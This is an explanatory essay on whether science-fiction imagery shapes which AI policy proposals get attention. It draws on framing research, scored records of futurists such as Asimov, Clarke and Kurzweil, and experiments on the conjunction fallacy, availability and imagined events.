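# Science-fiction imagery and the choice of AI policy proposals

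## What does it mean to choose a proposal for sounding like the future?

Artificial intelligence (AI) policy covers the laws, programmes and voluntary rules by which governments and companies try to steer the development and use of AI. Some policy proposals resemble science fiction much more than others. Robots with legal rights and people who merge with machines appeared in books and films long before anyone put either idea to a parliament or an investor. Other proposals are for complaints procedures or liability rules, which few novels centre on.

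Science-fiction imagery means the pictures, plots and devices that people recognise from science-fiction books and films, whether or not they have read or seen them. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in non-technical fields in Budapest. Fifty brought up science fiction without prompting, although only 15 of the 60 said they liked it. Asked to imagine a bad distant future, one student answered only "Like the Matrix!" Another had never seen *Terminator* but thought it had influenced him anyway.

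Some writers suspect that certain AI policy proposals win attention because they match a picture of the future that people know from science fiction, and not because anyone has compared them with the alternatives. Finn (2026), in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence*, finds "curious roots in speculative fiction" in the current debate about how to govern AI. The suspicion is only about why people notice a proposal, and a proposal's resemblance to science fiction is not evidence for or against its quality.

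No single study has established that people choose AI policy proposals for sounding like the future. The closest scholarly statement is in Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), which examines one manifesto-style text from each of three camps: people who fear that advanced AI will wipe out humanity, people who want to speed AI up, and critics concerned with present harms such as bias and surveillance. They argue that such shared visions of the future, which scholars call sociotechnical imaginaries, narrow the range of policies that seem viable. But they leave to later research how these visions reach policymakers, which remains unclear and could be through lobbying, the media or some other channel.

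Other studies address only parts of this question. Brewer and Cuddy, in *Who thinks we’ll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?*, surveyed 1,015 members of the US public and found that science-fiction viewing was associated with support for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Such a survey cannot show whether the films produced the support or the supporters chose the films, and liking a technology is different from ranking policies. Young and Carpenter ran an experiment on science fiction and the proposed ban on autonomous weapons. They write in Good Authority that some scholars had credited popular fiction with enabling political action, but that nobody had really tested the effect.

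### Attention, adoption and merit

A proposal's attention, adoption and merit each need separate evidence, though it is easy to assume that a widely discussed proposal is winning and therefore good. Agenda attention is the notice a proposal gets from the press, the public and officials. Adoption comes later, when a government selects one idea among its competitors and formally makes it policy, which is roughly how *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) defines it. Merit depends on how the proposal's expected results compare with those of other remedies and of doing nothing.

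American state legislation illustrates the gap between attention to AI proposals and their adoption. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, state lawmakers introduced 634 bills related to AI in 2024 and enacted 99. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 144. The number of bills nearly doubled, but the share enacted fell from about 16% to 12%. Bills are only a rough measure of attention, since a legislator can introduce one that others ignore.

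Whether a proposal is adopted also depends on factors that have little to do with its imagery or merit. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) reports that 29 states had enacted AI laws by the middle of 2026, compared with 39 at the same point a year earlier. One likely reason for the drop was pressure from the federal government, which wanted to override state rules. Adoption also doesn't establish that a proposal is good, because, as Signé notes, there is often a gap between the policy a government adopts and the outcomes it achieves.

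Political scientists have long doubted that governments start with a problem and then look for the best answer. Signé traces the doubt to the "garbage can" model of Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in which organisations contain, among other things, "solutions looking for issues to which they might be an answer". Kingdon later turned this into an account of three separate streams: recognised problems, worked-out policy ideas, and the political mood. An idea gets onto the agenda when the streams meet, often briefly, after a crisis or through a determined advocate. Analysts in the policy stream do compare options. But the conditions for success that later researchers drew from Kingdon's account are technical feasibility, fit with prevailing values and acceptable cost, and a proposal can meet all of them without anyone comparing it with another.

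The hypothesis is primarily about which proposals get attention. Most proposals that get attention never become law, but they can still take up months in which a committee might have examined a better one. Officials have limited time, and Signé notes that when an agenda is badly managed, low-impact issues use up resources while critical ones wait.

### Diagnosis and remedy

Most proposals have a diagnosis, which describes the problem and its seriousness, and a remedy, which sets out what should be done. These terms come from research on framing, the presentation of the same matter in different words or images, which may change how people judge it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, wrote that frames typically "diagnose, evaluate, and prescribe". His example was the cold-war frame in American news, in which journalists presented a foreign civil war as a problem, communist rebels as its cause, and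 American support for the other side as the cure.

A bundled proposal pairs one diagnosis with one remedy, so that accepting the diagnosis seems to commit the reader to the remedy. Even if every statement in it is true, it leaves out other remedies, and people can debate vigorously without considering them. Entman describes the American argument over Iraq before the Gulf War of 1991, in which the news offered two remedies: war soon, or sanctions first with war probably to follow. Politicians and journalists argued hard over the choice. The press did not report negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option, so it gained few supporters and no one was under pressure to consider it.

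There is good experimental evidence, mainly about climate change, that dislike of a remedy can make people doubt the problem. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports several studies of this effect. In one experiment, summarised by Duke Today (2014), participants read a scientific statement about rising temperatures and then a policy to deal with it. When the policy was a carbon tax or some other regulation, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement indicated. When the policy relied on the free market, 55% did. Democrats' answers did not change with the policy, but in a further study, on crime, supporters of gun control showed the same kind of motivated doubt. The hypothesis about science-fiction imagery depends on the reverse effect, in which a gripping diagnosis makes people more willing to accept a remedy, and Campbell and Kay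 did not test that.

### Two remedies for one problem

Even a strong diagnosis is not enough to choose between remedies. Suppose a problem has a 60% chance of being real and would cause a loss of 100 if it is. Remedy A costs 5 and removes 20% of the loss. Remedy B costs 8 and removes 40%. The government can pursue only one remedy, and it pays for that remedy whether or not the problem turns out to be real.

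The expected loss is 60. Remedy A removes a fifth of that, or 12, and costs 5, so the expected net gain is 7. The table repeats the calculation for B, and for a second case in which new evidence has raised the chance that the problem is real to 90%.

| Chance that the problem is real | Doing nothing | Remedy A | Remedy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 12 − 5 = 7 | 24 − 8 = 16 |
| 90% | 0 | 18 − 5 = 13 | 36 − 8 = 28 |

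An advocate of A can truthfully say that A is better than doing nothing and that the new evidence has made it more valuable than before. But A is still the wrong choice because B is better, and the stronger diagnosis has widened B's lead from 9 to 15.

The result does not depend on the two probabilities in the table. If *p* is the chance that the problem is real, A yields 20*p* − 5 and B yields 40*p* − 8, so B beats A whenever *p* exceeds 15%. B is better than doing nothing once *p* exceeds 20%, and A only once *p* exceeds 25%. The government should therefore do nothing if *p* is below 20% and choose B if it is above. Because A is never the best option, an advocate who spends a whole book raising the reader's estimate of *p* has given no reason to prefer A.

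Information about the remedies could justify choosing A. If B removed less than 25% of the loss instead of 40%, A would be the better choice at the original odds. If B had no hope of passing the legislature, A might be the best available option. And if the government could afford both and their effects simply added up, it should adopt both. A bundled proposal leaves out this information, and a film can supply it only as fictional evidence, meaning events in a story used as if they were observations of the world. Real estimates are far less certain than these round numbers, but uncertainty about A and B is a reason to examine both.

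### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypothesis is right, then of two remedies that informed judges rate as equally good, the one that calls up a familiar film should get more press coverage and more mentions by officials. The judges would have to rate plain descriptions so that the imagery could not sway them too. The attention may also be hostile. Most of the students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed treated science fiction as exaggeration with some truth in it, and the researchers warn that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble a film plot. A count of headlines would include both ridicule and enthusiasm, so a proposal could gain agenda attention from its imagery while losing credibility.

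The hypothesis also implies that people who propose vivid remedies seldom compare them with others. One can check this by noting whether the writer of each proposal names a rival remedy and estimates its results. Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading of three manifestos gives the prediction some support. They find that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of human extinction, presents a global "off switch" for the development of superintelligent AI as the only viable intervention, while the investor Marc Andreessen treats free markets and faster technology as the only way to achieve prosperity. The third manifesto weakens the case. It comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which rejects speculative futures but, on their reading, also holds that AI will entrench injustice unless people take up its own programme of community-led reform. So advocates can pair a diagnosis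 with a single remedy without drawing on science fiction. Three manifestos are also a small sample, and nobody expects a manifesto to set out its rivals' merits. The proper test is whether vivid proposals omit comparisons more often than dull ones of the same genre.

The remaining prediction is that rewording a proposal in dull terms changes how people rank it. It is well known that wording can reverse a ranking. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky that Entman recounts, participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. 72% of participants chose the certain option. When the experimenters described the same two programmes by the number who would die, 22% chose it. But that experiment varied whether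 outcomes were described as gains or losses, and it didn't use science-fiction imagery.

In a recent experiment on AI, by contrast, describing the systems in human-like language made no substantial difference to people's views. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 US residents, most of whom read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Some read human-like descriptions, for instance that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read the same content in mechanical terms, for instance that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on topics such as loss of human control, the replacement of workers and safety testing. Views did shift in a separate group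 of 97 who read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI.

This is evidence that vocabulary alone has little effect, at least after a single reading. It does not refute the prediction, because Hou and colleagues measured opinions about AI, while the prediction is about how people rank policies, and because a verb such as "think" is a much weaker stimulus than a plot that everybody knows. The warning articles differed from the other texts in substance as well as tone, so readers may have changed their opinions in response to the articles' claims. A direct test would give people several policies with identical costs and effects, vary only the imagery, and ask for a ranking.

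### Other explanations for the same attention

A proposal that looks like science fiction may succeed for other reasons. The proposer may have promoted it out of self-interest. Signé cites research that portrays large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs", who promote both the problems and the solutions that suit them. People may also have been persuaded by a sound argument, or by a historical analogy, as could have happened with one of the warnings that Hou and colleagues used, which likened the power of AI to that of nuclear weapons. Or any vivid story might have worked as well, whether or not it was futuristic. After an experiment with state legislators, the researchers advised in LSE's *In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) against underestimating stories, and they did not limit this advice to stories about the future.

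The last of these is the hardest to rule out. If stories in general hold people's attention, an experiment that compares a cinematic proposal with a dull one will find an effect even when science fiction adds nothing. The experiment also needs a third version of the proposal that is equally vivid but set in an ordinary present-day town.

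## How well have futurists predicted the future?

Paying attention to futuristic proposals would be easier to defend if futurists were usually right. Futurists forecast technology and society decades ahead, and the target dates of thousands of these forecasts have now passed. People who scored them have reported success rates from 3% to 89%. Much of that spread comes from whose forecasts they chose and how they scored them.

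### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

The most relevant record belongs to Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. In 2022 the research group Arb Research scored their predictions for Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted to study people who had thought about the future but had not become famous for being right about it. Arb left out their stories and gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction. It used software and manual searches to find predictions in them.

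The scorers marked each prediction right, wrong or ambiguous, and counted near misses as ambiguous. They rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. They also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky's totals cover predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb generally gave them the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

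In the table, the percentages leave out the ambiguous cases. The last column is what remains after subtracting the technology predictions from the total.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Share right | Technology only | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% |

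Asimov's successes include his 1964 predictions that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and people would read documents and books on their phone screens. But he wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Of Heinlein's 17 difficult predictions that the scorers could settle, only one was correct. Some of his successes were easy predictions, such as that there would be no time travel. He predicted in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that medicine would have conquered it.

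Karnofsky concludes that the record is "fine", and Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, says Arb considers it not great but not terrible. Karnofsky had a stake in the answer, because he argues that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common objection is that nobody can say anything useful about the distant future. But he published the full list of predictions, and Arb offered readers $5 for each entry they persuaded it to correct.

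### Kurzweil's 86% and 7%

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting that machines will match human intelligence, has a much more disputed record. His admirers often repeat his claim to be 86% accurate. Of 147 predictions, he counted 115 as correct and 12 as "essentially correct" because they were only a year or two out. In 2022 a software engineer judged a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia exactly as written and found that 4 of 59 had come true, or 7%. Counting three additional borderline cases as correct gives 7 of 62, or 11%.

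The engineer had started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking only good or bad futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on roughly the first half of *Visions* (1997), and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10% on *Futurewise* (1998). Most of the others got no usable score because their predictions were too vague or too far in the future. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970), for example, contains few statements specific enough to check.

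Volunteers who rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions on a more forgiving scale reached results between the two extremes, and found his predictions much less accurate twenty years ahead than ten. According to Karnofsky, they rated about as many of the predictions for 2009 true or weakly true as false or weakly false. Of the predictions for 2019, they rated 52% outright false, and the false and weakly false outnumbered the true and weakly true by almost three to one.

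### *The Year 2000* and two surveys of forecasts

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation that Kahn had co-founded, published *The Year 2000*. It listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) had eight experts rate the forecasts on a five-point scale, and they judged about 45% correct. The highest ratings went to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and the lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while no other field was much above 50%. Albright attributes this difference to the trend that forecasters could follow in computing, where power was already rising steadily in 1967 and its cost was falling.

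Muehlhauser (2016) argues in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that the two men were far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their main list, which could simply mean that they gave each innovation a good chance. But Muehlhauser points out that they quoted odds of up to five to one (a probability of 83%) for a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, so they must have thought the innovations on the main list were likelier than that.

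*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the highest overall accuracy rate. Kott and Perconti took 81 forecasts about the year 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000 and had ten senior US Army scientists judge their accuracy. The average score was 76%. Twelve of the forecasts came from a novel, Ralph Peters's *The War in 2020*. Kott and Perconti decline to score the novel separately because novelists aim to entertain, but they call some of its accuracy "uncanny" and suggest it came from Peters's work as an army intelligence officer.

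*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) found a much lower success rate. Of 435 forecasts from government, United Nations and research-institute reports, about 35% succeeded. The rate was 37% for technology forecasts and 18% for economic forecasts, the lowest of any category.

The two surveys used very different tests. Kott and Perconti asked whether a working system existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if no army had adopted it. Mullins required the event to happen near the predicted date, with an allowed error of 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

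### Why the scorers disagree

Scores for the same book vary with the test used. Albright's panel passed about 45% of the 100 forecasts on the Kahn and Wiener list. Hines, a futurist who runs the graduate foresight programme at the University of Houston, marked the same list himself and found that 49% had clearly come true and another 25% were close, so a generous marker could report 74%. Mullins applied her test of dates to 32 checkable forecasts from the book and passed 12 of them, or 37.5%.

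Careful readers can grade the same prediction differently. Writing in 1983 about 2019, for example, Asimov said that the effects of waste and pollution would become "more apparent and unbearable with time" and that attempts to deal with them would become "more strenuous". He hoped that by 2019 technology would be helping to reverse the damage.

Arb marked this prediction as right. Environmental damage was more visible in 2019 than in 1983, and governments were doing more about it. The engineer who gave Kurzweil 7% refused to mark the prediction. Its first two parts are only that an existing trend will continue, by an unspecified amount, so they would have come true in almost any version of 2019. The last part is a hope, so it cannot turn out false.

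Arb counts the prediction among Asimov's 23 successes out of 52, a rate of 44%. On the stricter reading, it drops out of the count, leaving 22 out of 51, or 43%. Removing one prediction barely changes the rate, but if ten of his successes dropped out for the same reason, he would have 13 out of 42, or 31%, even though nobody had found another mistake.

Strict markers also give no credit for predictions that are partly right. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Only the book-sized ones were in real use, so the engineer marked the prediction false. Kott and Perconti let their judges give partial credit, and a judge using their scale might have called Kurzweil's prediction "somewhat true" and given it 0.25.

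Strict grading probably doesn't explain the whole gap between Asimov and Kurzweil. If every ambiguous case in Arb's data counts as wrong, Asimov still scores 35%, Clarke 40% and Heinlein 28%. Some of the difference must come from who was predicting and what they chose to predict. Kurzweil named dates and expected radical change in almost every part of life. Karnofsky notes that Clarke was often right because he said that progress would be unexciting.

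A forecaster can get a perfect score by making easy predictions. The economist Bryan Caplan has reported winning all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 2020, and he won by a month. His record is evidence that he chooses bets well, but it would not have helped anyone foresee a large change before it was nearly certain.

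To correct for difficulty, a scorer needs to know how well an ordinary educated person would have done on the same questions at the time. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies with such a baseline and found almost none. He also found that forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and that many forecasts were too vague to check. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on intelligence tests would count. He had commissioned Mullins's study hoping for a clearer answer, but judged that its results were also hard to learn from.

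### Futurists with one big idea

The software engineer's main finding was that the futurists with poor records tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject and knew most of those subjects only superficially. Kurzweil's big idea was that progress accelerates everywhere. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year and would be growing by more than a year every year within ten years. If that had happened, the average person's remaining life expectancy would have stopped shrinking. But life expectancy was growing by about 0.2 years a year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, with no sign of acceleration. Kaku's big idea was quantum physics, and he expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020.

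These writers also tended to treat a favourite technology as a cure for everything. In 1969 the designer Jacque Fresco wrote that automation and computers could probably, within ten years, give every American $100,000 a year for working three hours a week. The physicist Gerard O'Neill, who expected many space colonies by about 2010, saw spaceflight in the same way. Pessimists similarly let a single danger overwhelm everything else in their forecasts.

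The people with better records knew their subjects in detail and reviewed their own errors. They included Microsoft executives who wrote internal memos about the internet in the 1990s. But the engineer picked these people from memory because they had been right, so the comparison is weak evidence about what made them right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studied political experts over many years, also found that those who relied on one big idea forecast worse than those who drew on many. The evidence on the value of expertise conflicts. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions by Americans with what happened and found that specialists in a field did no better than anyone else.

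The habit of seeing cures everywhere could affect proposals as well as forecasts. Someone who believes that one technology will solve most problems has little reason to compare it with other remedies. A vivid picture of the future could plausibly lead to a bundled proposal in this way, although none of these scorers looked for this effect.

### Better on what is possible than on when or with what effect

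Futurists may also be good at one kind of prediction and bad at another, which a percentage doesn't show. *Futurism's Track Record* is a forum post by someone who tracked down many old predictions. The writer's impression is that futurists judged what would be technically possible far better than educated people generally did at the time. They were often too optimistic about dates, and they showed little ability to foresee a technology's long-term social consequences or which inventions people would want to buy.

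Good evidence supports the point that futurists predict technology better than its consequences. All three writers Arb assessed did worse on the economy and culture than on technology, with Asimov's success rate dropping from 73% on technology to 32% on the economy and culture. Wise found the same pattern in the older American predictions, fewer than half of which had come true or were coming true.

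The evidence on dates is more mixed. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and that quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were best at predicting when. They found no general optimism about dates, since forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. Mullins found the same. But neither result rules out optimism, because a delay can be measured only once the event has happened. The average delay therefore leaves out forecasts of things that still don't exist, such as human hibernation.

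Futurists have been worst at predicting when a machine will arrive and what it will do to jobs, families or wars. Policymakers need both answers, because knowing that a machine will one day be possible does not tell a government whether to act this year or in twenty years. A reader of *Futurism's Track Record* added that missing a development entirely, as many futurists missed the web, is worse than predicting one too early. Most of these assessments cannot detect such omissions because they start from the predictions people made. Kott and Perconti call this a profound limitation of their own study.

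### The record in 2026

Kurzweil has long predicted that AI will reach human level in 2029. The date of this forecast, his best known, has not yet arrived, and many experts once thought it absurdly early. Some current forecasts are even earlier. In its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the same month Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally put the chance of "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) before 2028 at 65%. By this he means roughly a system that can do the mental tasks that people typically can.

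These milestones are not identical to Kurzweil's, and one forecast cannot prove another right, but his date no longer looks eccentric. A success rate gives a prediction about the arrival of human-level AI the same weight as one about computer cables, so if he turns out to be right, his strict score will rise only from 4 out of 59 (7%) to 5 out of 60 (8%).

Several of his other predictions have come true late. He expected that by 2019 computers would be making their own art and music and people would be starting to form deep relationships with artificial personalities. The engineer marked the art and music prediction wrong in 2022, and it was wrong for 2019, but by 2026 both computer-made art and relationships with artificial personalities had become familiar. He also expected carbon nanotube chips to dominate by 2019, but they still do not. The late successes fit the view that futurists are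 better at predicting what will happen than when it will happen.

*Science Fiction Predictions of AI* (Yu, 2026) scored well-known stories on how well they predicted 15 features of AI, covering how developers actually built and sold it and what it could do. Ted Chiang's 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* came first with 65 out of 100. Its characters spend years teaching and correcting digital creatures, and struggle to pay for their upkeep after the company that made them fails. Chiang did not foresee that developers would train one enormous model on a mass of text. None of the top five stories scored any points for predicting that AI would make research discoveries, as it now does.

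Heinlein, who had the worst non-fiction record of the Big Three, came fourth with *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966). In the novel, two people teach a computer what is funny by sorting its jokes, much as developers now use human ratings to train chatbots. The computer also becomes self-aware once it has enough components, but Yu does not count that as a forecast of how larger models gained new abilities.

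Yu chose the features after the events and searched a very large literature for the best matches. Writers have published so many different stories that a few were likely to fit whatever happened. A reader in 1966 could not have known that the scene with the jokes would prove a better guide than the awakening. Yu doesn't treat the ranking as a test of literary foresight either, and agrees with the novelist Ursula Le Guin that science fiction describes rather than predicts.

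### Right about the problem, wrong about the remedy

Even a perfect forecaster could recommend a bad policy, and none of these scorings tested the quality of recommendations. Arb sorted predictions by technology, economy and culture, and did not compare the writers' recommendations with other policies. Kahn and Wiener wrote that their book emphasised "problems, not solutions", so scoring their 100 forecasts measures at most how well they diagnosed problems. Kott and Perconti came closest to judging advice when they asked whether each forecast had pointed towards a promising line of research. They found that 89% had, but did not ask whether the same money would have achieved more elsewhere.

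Judging a remedy requires knowing what the alternatives achieved. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by forecasting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. His remedy was population control. He dismissed growing more food as a "stay of execution" unless population control went with it. Scoring the famine forecast as wrong leaves out the comparison a government would have needed, between what birth-control programmes and better farming could each do and at what cost. Over the following decades the world's food supply grew faster than its population, largely because farmers planted better seeds and used more fertiliser and irrigation.

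## Why would a familiar picture of the future make a proposal convincing?

Futurists have a mixed record, so readers have little reason to trust a picture of the future just because it is vivid or familiar. Psychologists and other writers have suggested several reasons why such a picture might persuade people anyway. Good experiments support some of these reasons, but the experimenters mostly measured how likely people thought an event was, and none of them asked people to choose between policies.

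### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the main argument against reasoning from films in his essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He writes that more than half the time when he introduces the subject of advanced AI, people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots. They don't claim that the films are true, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* story. The film is, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "not believed, but it is available", so people still ask whether a very smart AI didn't lead to nuclear war in it, as though it had recorded events on another planet.

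One problem is that storytellers choose events for their entertainment value. Yudkowsky borrows an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A film in which humanity suddenly dies out without warning would be no fun to watch, although that outcome may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. Another problem is that a story has to follow a single course of events. A forecaster can say that the hero's weapon has a 30% chance of being a sword and a 20% chance of being a crowbar, but a novelist has to choose one weapon.

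Yudkowsky objects most to using a film as the starting point. Asking whether AI will put people in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, singles out one very specific possibility from an enormous number. He calls it a "100-bit" proposition, an illustrative figure which means that the claim starts with odds of about one to 2<sup>100</sup>. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so 98 bits bring them to one to four, and another ten bring them to 256 to one. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed just to make the possibility worth discussing, and someone who begins with the film has skipped gathering it.

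The starting point also affects which questions people ask. Films about robot armies lead people to discuss who will win and forget that developers could build many different kinds of mind. Yudkowsky compares journalists who ask whether the future will be like *2001* or like *A.I.* to someone who asks whether the government should cut benefits for disabled veterans or raise taxes on the rich. Both questions leave out other answers, much as American news before the Gulf War left out the option of negotiating.

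His evidence is anecdotal and includes one of his own mistakes. In a discussion of brain implants, he once caught himself objecting that a character in a novel had lost most of his hardware. Such anecdotes cannot show how often people reason this way, or whether it changes the policies they prefer. A film can also give people a hypothesis that they then test. Yudkowsky, who wants people to worry about advanced AI, complains that starting with *Terminator* makes them take the subject less seriously, which Vicsek and Pinter also feared.

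### Details that make a forecast feel likelier

The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging a scenario more probable than a less detailed version of it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for it at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of their 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second scenario cannot happen without the first, so it cannot be more probable, but the forecasters gave it a probability more than three times as high.

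The table shows this result and two similar ones. The flood estimates came from students at the University of British Columbia. All the figures are geometric means, which a few very high guesses affect less than they would an ordinary average.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Outcome alone | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
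| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |

Each forecaster saw only one version, so, as Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy*, nobody could have read the shorter version as a suspension of relations without an invasion. Tversky and Kahneman argue that the invasion offers a plausible path to the suspension, and that people judge probability partly by how coherent a story is. From other experiments they concluded that adding a cause or motive tends to raise the estimate when it explains the event, seems fairly likely and would not have come to mind unprompted. The causes and motives in a well-made plot often meet all three conditions.

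The same habit can make a long chain of events seem more likely than it is. Suppose that a forecast has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If other routes to the same ending add 10 percentage points, the ending has a 43% chance. The whole story is less likely than its ending, but it can feel more likely because each step seems probable and leads naturally to the next.

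Remedies share this weakness with warnings. A plan usually works only if several things go right, but it can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people who judge by scenarios will think the plan more likely to succeed than fail, even when the two are equally probable. But multiplying probabilities carelessly can make a scenario look less likely than it is. If the first two steps in the example make each of the other three 95% likely, the full chain has a 55% chance.

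Later researchers have replicated the fallacy, mostly with descriptions of people. In the best-known version, participants read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. Critics replied that participants had misunderstood words such as "probability" and "and", and that the effect would disappear if people estimated numbers of cases. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested this with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. One group estimated that 10 out of 100 people like Linda would be bank tellers, and another estimated that 19 would be bank tellers and feminists. However, the researchers found no such effect with a second character, James.

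*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) reports the fallacy again in three studies of adults. Some made the error even with poker chips, where they could have calculated the odds. Thinking aloud reduced errors about people but not about poker chips. Neither replication tested forecasts of world events, so applying the result to AI scenarios still depends mainly on the original experiments.

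Those experiments do not show how common the error is in ordinary life, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their questions to provoke it. Simple changes to the questions could make it much rarer. In one question, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men of any age who had had one. The share making this error fell to 25% when students estimated numbers out of 100 men, and to 11% when they also began by estimating how many were over 55. Adding the invasion raised the forecasters' average estimate, but only to about one in 200, which might not move a government to act.

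### Imagining an event

Merely imagining an event may make people expect it. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming presidential election. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than did those who imagined a Ford victory. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for the reigning college football champions. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record. Some students in each experiment also had to explain the imagined event, which made no further difference.

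Other psychologists have reported results similar to Carroll's, according to the futurist Jane McGonigal, who encourages people to imagine the future in detail. Whatley and Agar (2025), critics of futurism, quote her as conceding that vivid, realistic imagining "convinces us that the event is more likely to actually happen". A film could plausibly have the same effect, since it spares its audience the effort of imagining. But Carroll's students had just imagined ordinary events with familiar outcomes, and a film about a nonexistent machine, half remembered years later, may work differently.

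### When history offers few examples

Carroll explained his results by availability, the ease with which examples of something come to mind. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) reported experiments in which 877 people used this ease to judge how common or probable things were. Ease is usually a good guide, because common things are easier to remember, but other influences can distort it. For example, R is more common as the third letter of English words than as the first, but more than two thirds of participants in an experiment that Kitzmann and Mistele describe in *The Availability Heuristic* said the opposite. People find it easier to think of words by their first letter.

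Drezner, a scholar of international politics, uses availability to explain why people bring up *Terminator* when they discuss AI. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, he argues that history contains few cases of a new technology threatening to end the world, so experts and the public turn to fiction. For example, when Ian Hogarth, co-author of an annual report on AI, warned about "God-like AI" in the Financial Times, he compared it to real experiments that alter dangerous viruses, but also referred to *Jurassic Park*.

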